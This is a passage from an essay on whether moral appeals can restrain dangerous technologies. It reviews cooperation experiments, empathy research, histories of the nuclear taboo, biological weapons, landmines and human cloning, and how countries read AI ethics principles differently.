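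The researchers also asked participants how attached they felt to their local community, their country and "the world as a whole". A follow-up paper, *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* (Buchan et al., 2011), reported that people who identified with the world gave more to the world pool, even after allowing for how much they expected others to give. *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023) estimated that people who identified most strongly with the world gave the world pool 1.77 more of their ten tokens than those who identified least. They also gave 1.28 more tokens to a national pool and 1.34 more to a local one.

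This is good news for Hans Küng and others who ask people to treat humankind as their family, because it suggests that people can do so without neglecting their neighbours. But identification with the world was weaker than national or local identification in all six countries, and in Russia it had no significant link with giving to the world pool. Global identification may also be hard to strengthen. Grimalda et al. cite an experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic in which drawing people's attention to the global side of the crisis did not increase their donations. Still, *Local Reasons to Give Globally* (Buchan, Jeong and Ward, 2017) found in South Korea and the United States that strong attachment to a local group can extend to the whole world.

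### Compatriots and foreigners in 42 countries

Buchan's participants gave about as much to the world pool as to a national pool with the same returns. But they did not know which foreigners they were helping, and some of the money from either pool went to their neighbours. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) tested national loyalty more directly, with 18,411 people in 42 countries.

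Each person made twelve decisions online, playing a prisoner's dilemma with a different partner each time. Both players started each time with 10 units of money and could give any number to the other, who would receive double. If both gave everything, each would end up with 20 units, and if both kept everything, each would have 10. Someone who kept everything while the partner gave everything would have 30 and leave the partner with nothing. Some partners were from the same country, some were from another country and some were of unknown nationality.

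Participants gave away about 41 per cent of their units on average. In all 42 countries they gave more to compatriots than to the other partners, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The overall difference was small, at 0.22 standard deviations. If two groups differed by that much, a random member of the more generous group would give more than a random member of the other about 56 times in 100. The difference was 0.23 in the United States, 0.32 in Russia and 0.38 in China. It was largest in Venezuela, at 0.44, and smallest in Peru, at 0.05.

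Romano and his colleagues tested several theories that predict large differences between countries. Some predict that people trust outsiders more where courts and governments work well, or where a world religion teaches them to treat strangers fairly. Others predict that people favour their own group more where infectious disease is common, where kinship ties are strong or where it is hard to form new relationships. None of these factors predicted how much people favoured their compatriots, and this favouritism differed no more between culturally distant countries than between similar ones. Individuals within a country varied nearly ten times as much as countries did.

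Concern for reputation did not explain the preference for compatriots either. When researchers told participants that half of their decisions would be published under a pseudonym, people gave more in those decisions, but to foreigners as well as compatriots. People also expected compatriots to give more than others would, and those expectations were associated with favouring compatriots. Some of the preference may therefore reflect distrust of foreigners' intentions rather than indifference to their welfare.

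Most participants made their choices without real money at stake. In Brazil, India and Poland, the researchers paid a randomly chosen share of participants according to their decisions, and these people favoured compatriots as much as unpaid participants did.

*Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* (2023) found that, in six societies including the United States and China, people with a strong sense of belonging to humanity favoured their compatriots much less than others did. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries about how they would split money between people close to them and strangers. In countries where people split the money more equally, they also trusted a wider range of people. The pattern across countries suggested that economic incentives and democracy partly shape how far altruism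 extends.

A recent study shows that even a trivial distinction can divide people. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) put 1,850 people into teams based on a colour-identification task and had them compete for a bonus against a member of the other team. The participants then chose repeatedly between keeping more money and giving up a little to help another player considerably. The odds of helping were more than four times as high when the other player was a teammate. For example, someone who helped opponents 20 per cent of the time would help teammates about 53 per cent of the time.

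People favoured their own team in every country studied, but by different amounts. Unlike Romano and his colleagues, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found more favouritism in countries with less effective governments. They also found more where religion mattered more, which is not what you would expect if religion widened people's loyalties. The two experiments used different games and different kinds of group, so it is unclear which result would hold for relations between nations.

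The participants who cared most about others in general also discriminated most between teammates and opponents. This result fits Reinhold Niebuhr's claim that nations can turn personal unselfishness into collective selfishness, and Joshua Greene's theory that moral feelings evolved to help people cooperate within groups.

### What people call good and what they do

The World Values Survey and similar studies record what people say they value. In *The cognitive and cultural foundations of moral behavior* (2018), Benjamin Purzycki, an anthropologist who studies religion, and his colleagues compared such statements with how people behave. They asked more than 600 people at eight sites around the world what makes a person good or bad. The participants included foragers, herders, small farmers and people who depended entirely on markets.

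The participants also played a game that made cheating easy. Each had 30 coins, two cups and a die with sides of two colours. Before each roll, the player silently chose a cup. If the die showed one colour, the coin was supposed to go in that cup. Otherwise, it was supposed to go in the other one. The money in the two cups went to different people, such as the player and a stranger who lived far away but shared the player's religion. Nobody else could know which cup a player had chosen. But honest players would put about 15 coins in each cup on average, so the researchers could detect cheating across a group.

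People who had mentioned honesty or dishonesty when describing good and bad people were slightly more likely to follow the rules, so professed morality weakly predicted conduct. Religious beliefs predicted it better. In a later study of up to 15 sites, Bendixen and Purzycki found no reliable link across cultures between cooperating and believing that one's god cares about morality. They noted some earlier evidence that people cooperate more when they believe a god watches and punishes them. If so, religion may encourage cooperation partly by making people expect detection and a penalty, as an arms inspector does.

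### Compassion for large numbers and for outsiders

The signatories of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto worried that "mankind" was too abstract to move people. The psychologist Paul Slovic has spent much of his career studying this problem. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1997, people valued a plan to provide clean water to Rwandan refugees more highly if it would save 4,500 lives in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000. Slovic argues that the first deaths in a disaster affect people strongly and each further death affects them less, so they can feel much the same about very different losses.

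Paul Slovic and others have argued that people care more about one identified victim than about many anonymous ones. In *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic gave participants $5 and asked for donations to fight hunger. Participants gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people, and $1.43 after reading both.

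This second finding has not held up well. A replication with about 1,000 people by Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman found no difference between responses to the identified victim and responses to the statistics. An earlier review by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found a very small average effect. A campaign against engineered pathogens would probably gain little by replacing its casualty estimates with the story of one child.

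A recipient's nationality also affects how much people give. *Factors impacting effective altruism* (2025) describes three studies in which people gave more to a charity for children in their own country than to one for children elsewhere, and another in which people would donate about 30 per cent more to flood victims from their own country.

Empathy for one's own group can also make people treat outsiders worse. In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm* (2017), Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe studied Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' attitudes to refugees and Greeks' attitudes to Germans. People who felt more empathy for the outsiders were more willing to help them and less willing to let them come to harm. More empathy for their own group had the opposite effect. The gap between people's empathy for the two groups mattered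 more than how empathetic they were in general.

An appeal to "compassion" could therefore backfire during an arms race if it mainly makes citizens think of the compatriots a rival might kill. The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a similar point in *Against Empathy* (2016). He defines empathy as feeling what another person feels, and compares it to a spotlight because it favors a few people, often attractive or familiar ones, over everyone else. Leaders can win support for a war by directing empathy toward the victims of an enemy's atrocity. Bloom wants people to care about others' welfare without feeling what they feel, and to use reason to decide how to help.

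Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne's *Escaping affect* (2011) supports a reply to Bloom. In their experiments, people felt less compassion for eight suffering children than for one only if they expected to be asked for a donation. If empathy could not cope with numbers, they should have felt less for the eight even when they expected no request. Cameron and Payne concluded that people suppress compassion when they fear it will demand too much of them. If they are right, the limits of empathy depend partly on motives, which people can change. A government could make compassion for foreigners easier by showing that restraint would not leave its own citizens defenceless.

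Bloom could answer that people still need reason to decide when to stop suppressing their feelings. His kind of compassion also suits dangerous technologies better in one respect, because nobody can share the feelings of people who have not been born. But officials cannot determine by reason alone how many fellow citizens they may put at risk to protect foreigners.

### Do people underestimate one another?

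People may hold back because they misjudge others' intentions, and the best evidence for this comes from climate change. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, and 89 per cent wanted their governments to do more. Our World in Data reports that, on average, respondents expected only 43 per cent of others in their country to be willing to contribute, and that people in every country underestimated their compatriots' willingness.

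Correcting such a mistake could matter a great deal in an assurance game, though it would not help in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose someone prefers to contribute only if her partner is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. She holds back if she puts that chance at 43 per cent, but contributes if she learns that it is 69 per cent, even though her values have not changed.

It is less clear that telling people the truth works. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. People in every country underestimated how many of their compatriots believed that humans contribute to climate change, by 7.5 per cent in Indonesia and 20.8 per cent in Brazil. Telling some participants the true figures did little to increase their willingness to change how they lived or their support for government action. They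 became slightly more willing to express their opinions, but that effect was too small to be certain.

The participants' lower estimate may also be closer to the number who would actually pay, since people can say yes in a survey without paying anything. Both studies also asked people about others in their own country. A Chinese official deciding whether to limit an AI programme needs to know what the American government will do, and would learn little about that from a survey of Chinese citizens.

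Buchan's experiment asked people to predict what others would contribute to a world pool, and most of those others lived abroad. Participants guessed too high almost as often as too low. Those who identified most strongly with the world overestimated contributions to the world pool, but predicted local and national contributions no less accurately than others did. An official with strong humanist convictions could make the same mistake and trust a rival that is secretly racing to build a dangerous technology.

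### What these games can show about states

People who behave generously in experimental games are not always generous elsewhere. Grimalda and colleagues cite a review that found an average correlation of 0.14 between behaviour in such games and behaviour outside them, so one accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the other. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (2025) warns that games with low stakes and small groups cannot show how large an effect will be in the real world, but it expects an influence that increases cooperation in a game to increase it outside too.

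A bigger problem for applying these results to states is that misplaced trust is much more dangerous for them. Romano's participants could lose at most ten units, set at the equivalent of 25 minutes' average pay. In the assurance game described earlier, restraint was the better choice for a state if it thought its rival was more than 50 per cent likely to show restraint too. If restraining alone might mean conquest and is worth −20 instead of 0, with the other payoffs unchanged, restraint is better only when 3*p* − 20(1 − *p*) is greater than *p* + 1, which requires the state to be more than 95 per cent confident in its rival. Leaders as trusting as the most generous participants could still refuse to restrain.

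Leaders also make these choices on other people's behalf. A president who trusts the wrong rival may lose citizens' lives and an election, whereas a participant in an experiment loses her own money. In *Beyond the group mind* (2003), Tim Wildschut and colleagues reviewed decades of experiments and found that groups generally competed more fiercely with other groups than individuals did with other individuals. Members of a group, such as a cabinet or company board, can encourage one another's greed and fear, and can justify a selfish choice as loyalty.

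Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, compared how leaders and ordinary citizens responded to 162 experimental treatments, and concluded that scholars exaggerate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. Officials could therefore share the small preference for compatriots that Romano found. Voters may strengthen that preference by punishing a leader who seems to put foreigners first, but the 89 per cent who want their governments to do more about climate change could weaken it by rewarding one who reaches an agreement.

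## Did moral appeals restrain earlier dangerous technologies?

The history of arms control is a harder test of moral appeals than any laboratory game. Campaigners have asked governments, in the name of humanity, to renounce nuclear weapons, biological weapons, landmines and human cloning. Landmines and cloning could not kill a whole population, so they are not dangerous technologies in the sense used here, but campaigners relied on moral argument against them at least as heavily as against nuclear weapons.

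### The nuclear taboo

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) argues that this is partly because officials came to think of nuclear use as wrong and in time hardly considered it. She considers the usual explanation, that fear of retaliation deters leaders, either wrong or incomplete. It cannot easily explain why the United States held back in wars against enemies that had no nuclear weapons.

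Much of Tannenwald's evidence comes from how American officials talked about the bomb. In 1945, President Truman's advisers mostly discussed how to use it, and few asked whether they should. By 1953, during the Korean War, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was complaining about a taboo on nuclear weapons and wanted to end it. In the Gulf War of 1991, President George H. W. Bush privately ruled out a nuclear strike on Iraq, even in reply to a chemical attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, Tannenwald credits this change to protest movements, countries without nuclear weapons and the United Nations. She also credits the eventual stalemate between the superpowers, so even she does not attribute the change to moral pressure alone.

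In a later article, Tannenwald sets out the rival explanation that states have an obvious interest in a convention against using nuclear weapons, because the weapons are so destructive and defence against them is so hopeless. A leader who feels no moral horror can still keep to the convention, because breaking it would make other countries readier to use their own bombs. Officials also had practical doubts. Scientists who studied the question for the Pentagon during the Vietnam War concluded that nuclear weapons would achieve little against troops scattered through forests. They also warned that American bases would make excellent targets if the Soviet Union gave the other side nuclear weapons.

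Both explanations predict restraint as long as a nuclear strike looks risky or useless. They differ when a strike looks useful and the enemy cannot reply in kind. Someone who feels a taboo should still refuse, while someone weighing costs and benefits may agree.

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a conventional and a nuclear missile strike. Participants read a fictional news report about al-Qaeda terrorists building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with either kind of missile, and both would kill about the same number of civilians. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, 19 per cent of participants preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had only a 45 per cent chance, 51 per cent preferred the nuclear strike. Press and his colleagues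 concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness.

Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave participants a choice more like Truman's. In their story, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can march on Tehran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad. Fifty-six per cent preferred the bomb when they expected it to kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 per cent when they expected it to kill two million. In another version, American aircraft would kill 100,000 people in Mashhad with conventional bombs, and 67 per cent preferred that to the march.

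The difference between 67 and 56 per cent roughly measures how much people minded that the bomb was nuclear. If most Americans felt a taboo, the difference should have been far larger. Killing twenty times as many people reduced support by only eight percentage points, as one would expect from Paul Slovic's work on compassion and large numbers.

Patriotism does not fully account for these answers. American officials wrote in 1950 that their public would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, while a larger share of people abroad would doubt that it was just. Schwartz (2024) tested this kind of assumption with surveys in the United States and India. He reports in Lawfare that people supported a nuclear attack by an allied or partner country as much as one by their own. Between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use even when a foreign government ordered it. However, none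 of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons, so respondents had no retaliation to fear.

Defenders of the taboo can answer that presidents, not survey participants, decide on nuclear strikes. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such experiments use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* points out that in an actual crisis, foreign policy experts would probably speak out as soon as anyone seriously proposed a strike, whereas the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave no opinion in Sagan's story. This objection is fair, but it attributes the restraint to a fairly small group of people. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports on experiments with variations of the Iran story that began in 2019. It found no general human approach to nuclear weapons, because answers depended on the context and the person, and it warns against assuming that leaders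 would avoid nuclear use in a deep crisis.

Given the surveys, public horror seems unlikely to stop a president who thinks a nuclear strike would save American soldiers. The surveys don't show whether officials feel an inhibition that the public lacks. The 1991 decision not to use nuclear weapons against Iraq suggests that some did, though Bush could also expect to win without them.

### The treaty that bans them

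Campaigners for abolition wanted governments to give up nuclear weapons. From 2013 they persuaded many governments to discuss the weapons in terms of their effects on the human body, and doctors explained at a series of conferences that no health service could cope with even one nuclear explosion over a city. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and only the Netherlands voted against it. The treaty forbids its members to possess nuclear weapons, use them or threaten to use them.

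All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty since. The United States, Britain and France immediately announced that they never intended to join, because they thought the treaty ignored the security problems that made deterrence necessary. Japan, the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, has not joined either. Like most of the treaty's other critics, it relies on American nuclear protection.

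The members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. UN secretary-general António Guterres told them that only total elimination could guarantee that nobody would use nuclear weapons again, as allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), the members agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but postponed the trust fund that would pay for it in the long term. Their declaration, quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), rejects deterrence as a "fallacy" and calls the weapons a threat "to the security of every state". Like the signatories of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, the members appealed to self-interest as well as compassion.

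The nuclear powers continued to resist disarmament and spent more on their arsenals, according to Yusupov's *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026). Five of them had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate towards disarmament, but disputes stymied the treaty's 2026 review (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

Supporters of the ban reply that a stigma has to grow before powerful countries respond to it. But so far the humanitarian argument has mainly persuaded governments that had no nuclear weapons to give up. South Africa is an unusual member because it once built six bombs. It dismantled them around 1990, however, when the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, long before anyone drafted the ban.

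### Biological weapons

Bill Joy thought the ban on biological weapons showed that countries could give up a whole class of technology. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce germ warfare, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He said mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States then sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Its drafters called the use of these weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Nearly every country has now joined the convention.

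Moral revulsion helped persuade Nixon to give up germ weapons. Many Americans were angry about their army's use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and thousands of sheep had died in 1968 near a site in Utah where the army was testing nerve gas. But Nixon's advisers also had strategic reasons. The United States could already deter attacks with its nuclear weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled asking him whether the country needed germ weapons as a deterrent, and Nixon replied that if anyone used germs on the United States, "we'll nuke 'em". Germs also take days to make soldiers ill, and a change in the wind can carry them to the wrong place.

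The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, stressed the danger that germ weapons would spread. A poor country could not afford a nuclear arsenal, but it might copy cheap germ weapons once the Americans had shown how to make them. The United States did not need germ weapons because it had nuclear ones, and its weaker enemies might want them, so it had more to lose than to gain from developing them further. Nixon gave them up even though American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that they could kill people across a very large area.

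Revulsion was probably not the main reason Nixon renounced germ weapons, since he kept thousands of nuclear warheads, which could kill even more people. But it helps explain why he renounced them in public, before any other country had promised to do the same. He expected credit for it at home and abroad.

The Soviet government signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Soviet scientists had proposed the worldwide campaign that eradicated smallpox, yet the Soviet military produced smallpox as a weapon. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible.

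The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to catch violations. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He was wrong, but he had no reliable way to find out. In an assurance game, a government with that belief will race even if it would prefer mutual restraint. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

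Soviet leaders built the arsenal despite the stigma and the treaty they had signed. But moral qualms did help to expose the programme eventually, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes and was troubled by the work, defected to Britain in 1989. The stigma also made the weapons less useful, since a government cannot deter an enemy with an arsenal that it denies having.

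### Landmines

Anti-personnel mines, which explode when stepped on, can kill civilians for decades after a war. In the 1990s the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities and activists, publicised the injuries and called for a complete ban. Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, treats the campaign as a hard test of the theory that activists can influence governments, because it concerned national security. He argues that the campaigners taught states to see their own interests differently.

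The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned a study of mine warfare since 1940 and discussed it with officers from eight countries in February 1996. The officers unanimously endorsed the conclusion of the ICRC's *Anti-Personnel Landmines* that mines had little or no effect on the outcome of hostilities. The Phnom Penh Post's *Mine ban a fight of "human compassion"* cites both the public conscience and this military judgement, which senior officers from 18 countries had by then endorsed. A defence minister could therefore support the ban out of compassion without believing that it would lose him a battle.

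Diplomats had been negotiating limits on mines in a forum where every state had to agree, and the heaviest users refused to accept strict ones. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed that forum. In October 1996 he invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months and sign a finished treaty, and 122 countries signed in December 1997. Members promised never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and have since destroyed more than 55 million.

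The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that President Bill Clinton championed a ban early on, but the United States stayed out because it thought it still needed mines in Korea. Even so, it used mines only once in the following decades, in Afghanistan in 2002, and produced no new ones. The stigma against mines apparently affected some governments that had rejected the treaty.

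In *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, Krause (2014) compares campaigns on landmines, nuclear weapons and other security issues. He finds that campaigners need money, strategic partners, uncertainty about the existing policy and a chance to present the issue in a new way. Opponents of landmines had all of these. They could present mines as a medical problem like an epidemic, and few generals would risk their careers to defend the weapons.

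Countries near Russia began to leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Baltic states had joined between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012 (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2025). The *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025) recommended withdrawal because security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated". The ministers wanted their forces to have flexibility and freedom of choice in defending NATO's eastern border. *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2025) gives a similar reason.

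Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, more bluntly described Russia as an aggressive, imperialist neighbour that had never joined the treaty and used mines ruthlessly, according to Ukranews' *Finland votes to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty over Russian threat*. Parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

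These governments had changed their estimate of the danger, and none said that it had stopped caring about civilians. The four ministers promised to keep protecting civilians under the laws of war, and Finland still supports the treaty's humanitarian goals. Suppose that going without mines would do a country 100 units of harm if Russia invaded, and that membership brings it 2 units of benefit in lives spared and in reputation. A government that puts the chance of invasion at 1 per cent expects 1 unit of harm from staying in the treaty, so it stays. If it raises its estimate to 5 per cent, it expects 5 units of harm, so it leaves, although its values have not changed.

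Experts disagree about whether mines would help. In *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?*, Tollefsen and Evans draw on their work at the ICRC to argue that new technology has made these mines much less relevant. Delval and Rogers think mines have shaped the battlefield in Ukraine, though their assessment includes anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows. If Tollefsen and Evans are right, the five countries gave up a humanitarian commitment for very little military benefit. But a government that fears invasion may not want to wait for experts to settle the question.

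The treaty still has 162 members, including recent joiners Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga (Associated Press, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, ABC News, 2026). Ukraine remains a member but says it has suspended the treaty during the war. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this, and researchers for the campaign found that Ukraine had used mines. Abramson reports that members also expressed "regret" over the withdrawals, wording that Brazil, Mexico and others considered too weak. In December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted US geographical restrictions on mine use.

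Finland plans to buy one million mines for €100 million. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) projects contracts by late 2027 and production from 2028. In June 2025 the president of the ICRC (2025) warned that the consensus against mines was starting to fracture. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people that year, the most since 2020. The withdrawals from the mine ban treaty can't have caused the increase, because the earliest took effect only that December and half the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria.

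### Human cloning

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Almost all governments agreed that nobody should produce a human baby this way. In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN to draft a binding treaty to ban it, and a quick agreement seemed possible.

But scientists can also clone human embryos for research and destroy them within days. The United States, Costa Rica, the Vatican and many Catholic countries wanted to ban this too, because they believed creating a human life in order to destroy it violated human dignity. Britain, Belgium, China and others wanted to ban only the cloning of babies. They also appealed to dignity, and argued the research might relieve suffering from incurable diseases.

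The governments all opposed cloned babies, so in Cass Sunstein's terms they already agreed on a particular outcome. Supporters of the wider ban rejected a treaty against cloned babies alone because they feared it would imply that cloning embryos and then destroying them was acceptable. In 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question.

In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. It calls on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Eighty-four countries voted for it, 34 voted against and 37 abstained. Germany voted in favour and France against, although they had proposed the treaty together. Britain and China said they would continue to allow research.

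"Inasmuch as" can mean either that all cloning violates dignity or that only some of it does. The vote therefore illustrates the complaint that shared moral language can hide disagreement. In this case, the disagreement prevented even the limited treaty that everyone could have accepted.

Nobody has shown that a cloned human baby exists. Many countries have banned attempts to make one, but would-be cloners have other reasons to hold back. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloned eggs, and many cloned animals have died young or had serious defects. A cloned child would also give a country no military or economic advantage. Research on cloned embryos had more to offer and continued, and American scientists obtained stem cells from them in 2013.

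### What the cases have in common

| Technology | Who accepted restraint | What else favoured restraint | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using nuclear weapons | Every nuclear power in practice | Fear of retaliation and of setting a precedent | Yes, since 1945 |
| Having nuclear weapons | Mostly countries without them | Little, for states that rely on deterrence | Nuclear powers never accepted it |
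| Biological weapons | Nearly every country on paper | Nuclear deterrence and fear that the weapons would spread | In the United States, but not in the Soviet Union |
| Landmines | Most countries, but not the United States, Russia or China | Officers' doubts about their value | In most member countries, but not near Russia |
| Cloning babies | Nearly every country, without a binding treaty | Danger to the child and little to gain | Yes, so far |

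Moral appeals did not clearly work on their own in any of these cases. They worked best when governments thought they were giving up something of little value. They failed when leaders believed their country's safety or power depended on the technology, as leaders of the nuclear powers do and leaders of Russia's neighbours came to believe. Restraint in using nuclear weapons comes closest to an exception, because American presidents decided against nuclear strikes on enemies that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. But the presidents also had practical reasons to refrain.

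Moral argument still achieved something that self-interest alone might not have. Officers who thought mines were nearly useless kept stockpiling them for decades, and it took a humanitarian campaign to make governments act on those doubts. Self-interest could play a larger part in the Montreal Protocol, because the main actors expected to gain from giving up a harmful product.

Four cases chosen because they are well known cannot show how much moral appeals contributed. We don't know, for example, what would have happened in the 1990s without the landmine campaign. Activists also tend to target weapons they have some hope of banning, so most of their successes would probably involve weapons of low military value even if moral appeals worked equally well against all weapons. The cases affected one another too, since Nixon could give up biological weapons partly because he kept nuclear weapons.

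A weapon's military value also depends partly on its moral reputation. Officers who expect their government to forbid a weapon will not train with it or plan around it, which makes it less useful to them. Stigma may therefore have caused some of the "low value" in these cases.

It would be strong evidence that moral appeals can work alone if a government under threat gave up a weapon it considered vital and was offered nothing in return. Ukraine may come closest, having given up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in the 1990s, when memories of the Chernobyl disaster were still fresh. But Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine received fuel for its power stations and security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States.

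## Do countries mean the same thing by the same AI principles?

When the UN debated cloning, governments that all appealed to human dignity wanted different bans. Governments, companies and international bodies have since written many sets of AI principles, and most use the same few words, such as "fairness" and "responsibility". If everyone meant the same thing by these words, negotiators would already have part of an agreement.

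The best-known early comparison is *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), in which Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena examined 84 documents. No principle appeared in all of them. Transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, and responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each.

The documents also gave the same words different meanings. Many praised responsible AI without defining responsibility. Some assigned it to developers and others to companies or institutions, and they disagreed about whether an AI system could itself be accountable. Two governments could therefore both endorse "responsibility" but blame different people after an accident. American and British organisations wrote more than a third of the documents, and none came from an individual African or South American country.

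### What UNESCO's members agreed to

Two years later, UNESCO's member states approved its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). All 193 supported it, according to UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). They included China, India and Russia but not the United States, which had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. The United States rejoined in 2023 and later gave notice that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

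ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, says the text commits members to principles such as human rights, transparency and fairness. But the policy database of the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes implementation as voluntary. UN India's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the approach a "multicultural and evolving framework", which leaves each country much room to interpret it.

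Parts of the text are fairly definite. It says that, as a rule, people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems. It also opposes using AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that some member states were known to use AI for such surveillance. A government that scans every face in its railway stations might reply that it is looking for criminals, not conducting mass surveillance, and the recommendation provides no court to settle the matter.

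Most of what is known about how countries use the recommendation concerns preparation. UNESCO has a method for assessing how ready a country is to apply it, and Bangladesh published its assessment in November 2025. An assessment can show a government which laws and skills it lacks, but it is not an inspection. A study by UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation found that companies have moved ahead with AI faster than they have put safeguards in place, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance*.

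### One principle, two readings

For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about what such principles mean where they live or work. The experts came from Bangladesh, France, Ghana, Jamaica, Kenya, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, the United States and Zambia. In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, the researchers asked them to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy, and then to discuss the risks of AI and how to govern it.

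The experts did not reject these values, but they often understood them differently from the global frameworks. Several connected fairness with access, because a system that treats all its users alike may still be unfair if many people have no electricity or internet connection. Transparency had to build trust as well as provide information. One expert described farmers who asked how an AI tool predicted rain. When nobody could explain it, they became uncomfortable about sharing their data, and a technical manual would probably not have reassured them.

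Privacy is the clearest example of a principle that can be read in two ways. Privacy laws usually protect individuals' control over their own data. One expert contrasted this with Māori culture, where people "talk about us, rather than I". Suppose a hospital trains an AI system on a woman's DNA with her consent. The hospital has respected her privacy on the individual reading, but on the collective reading it should also have consulted her relatives, because her DNA reveals a lot about theirs. Two countries could therefore both promise to protect privacy and still disagree about whether the hospital had done so.

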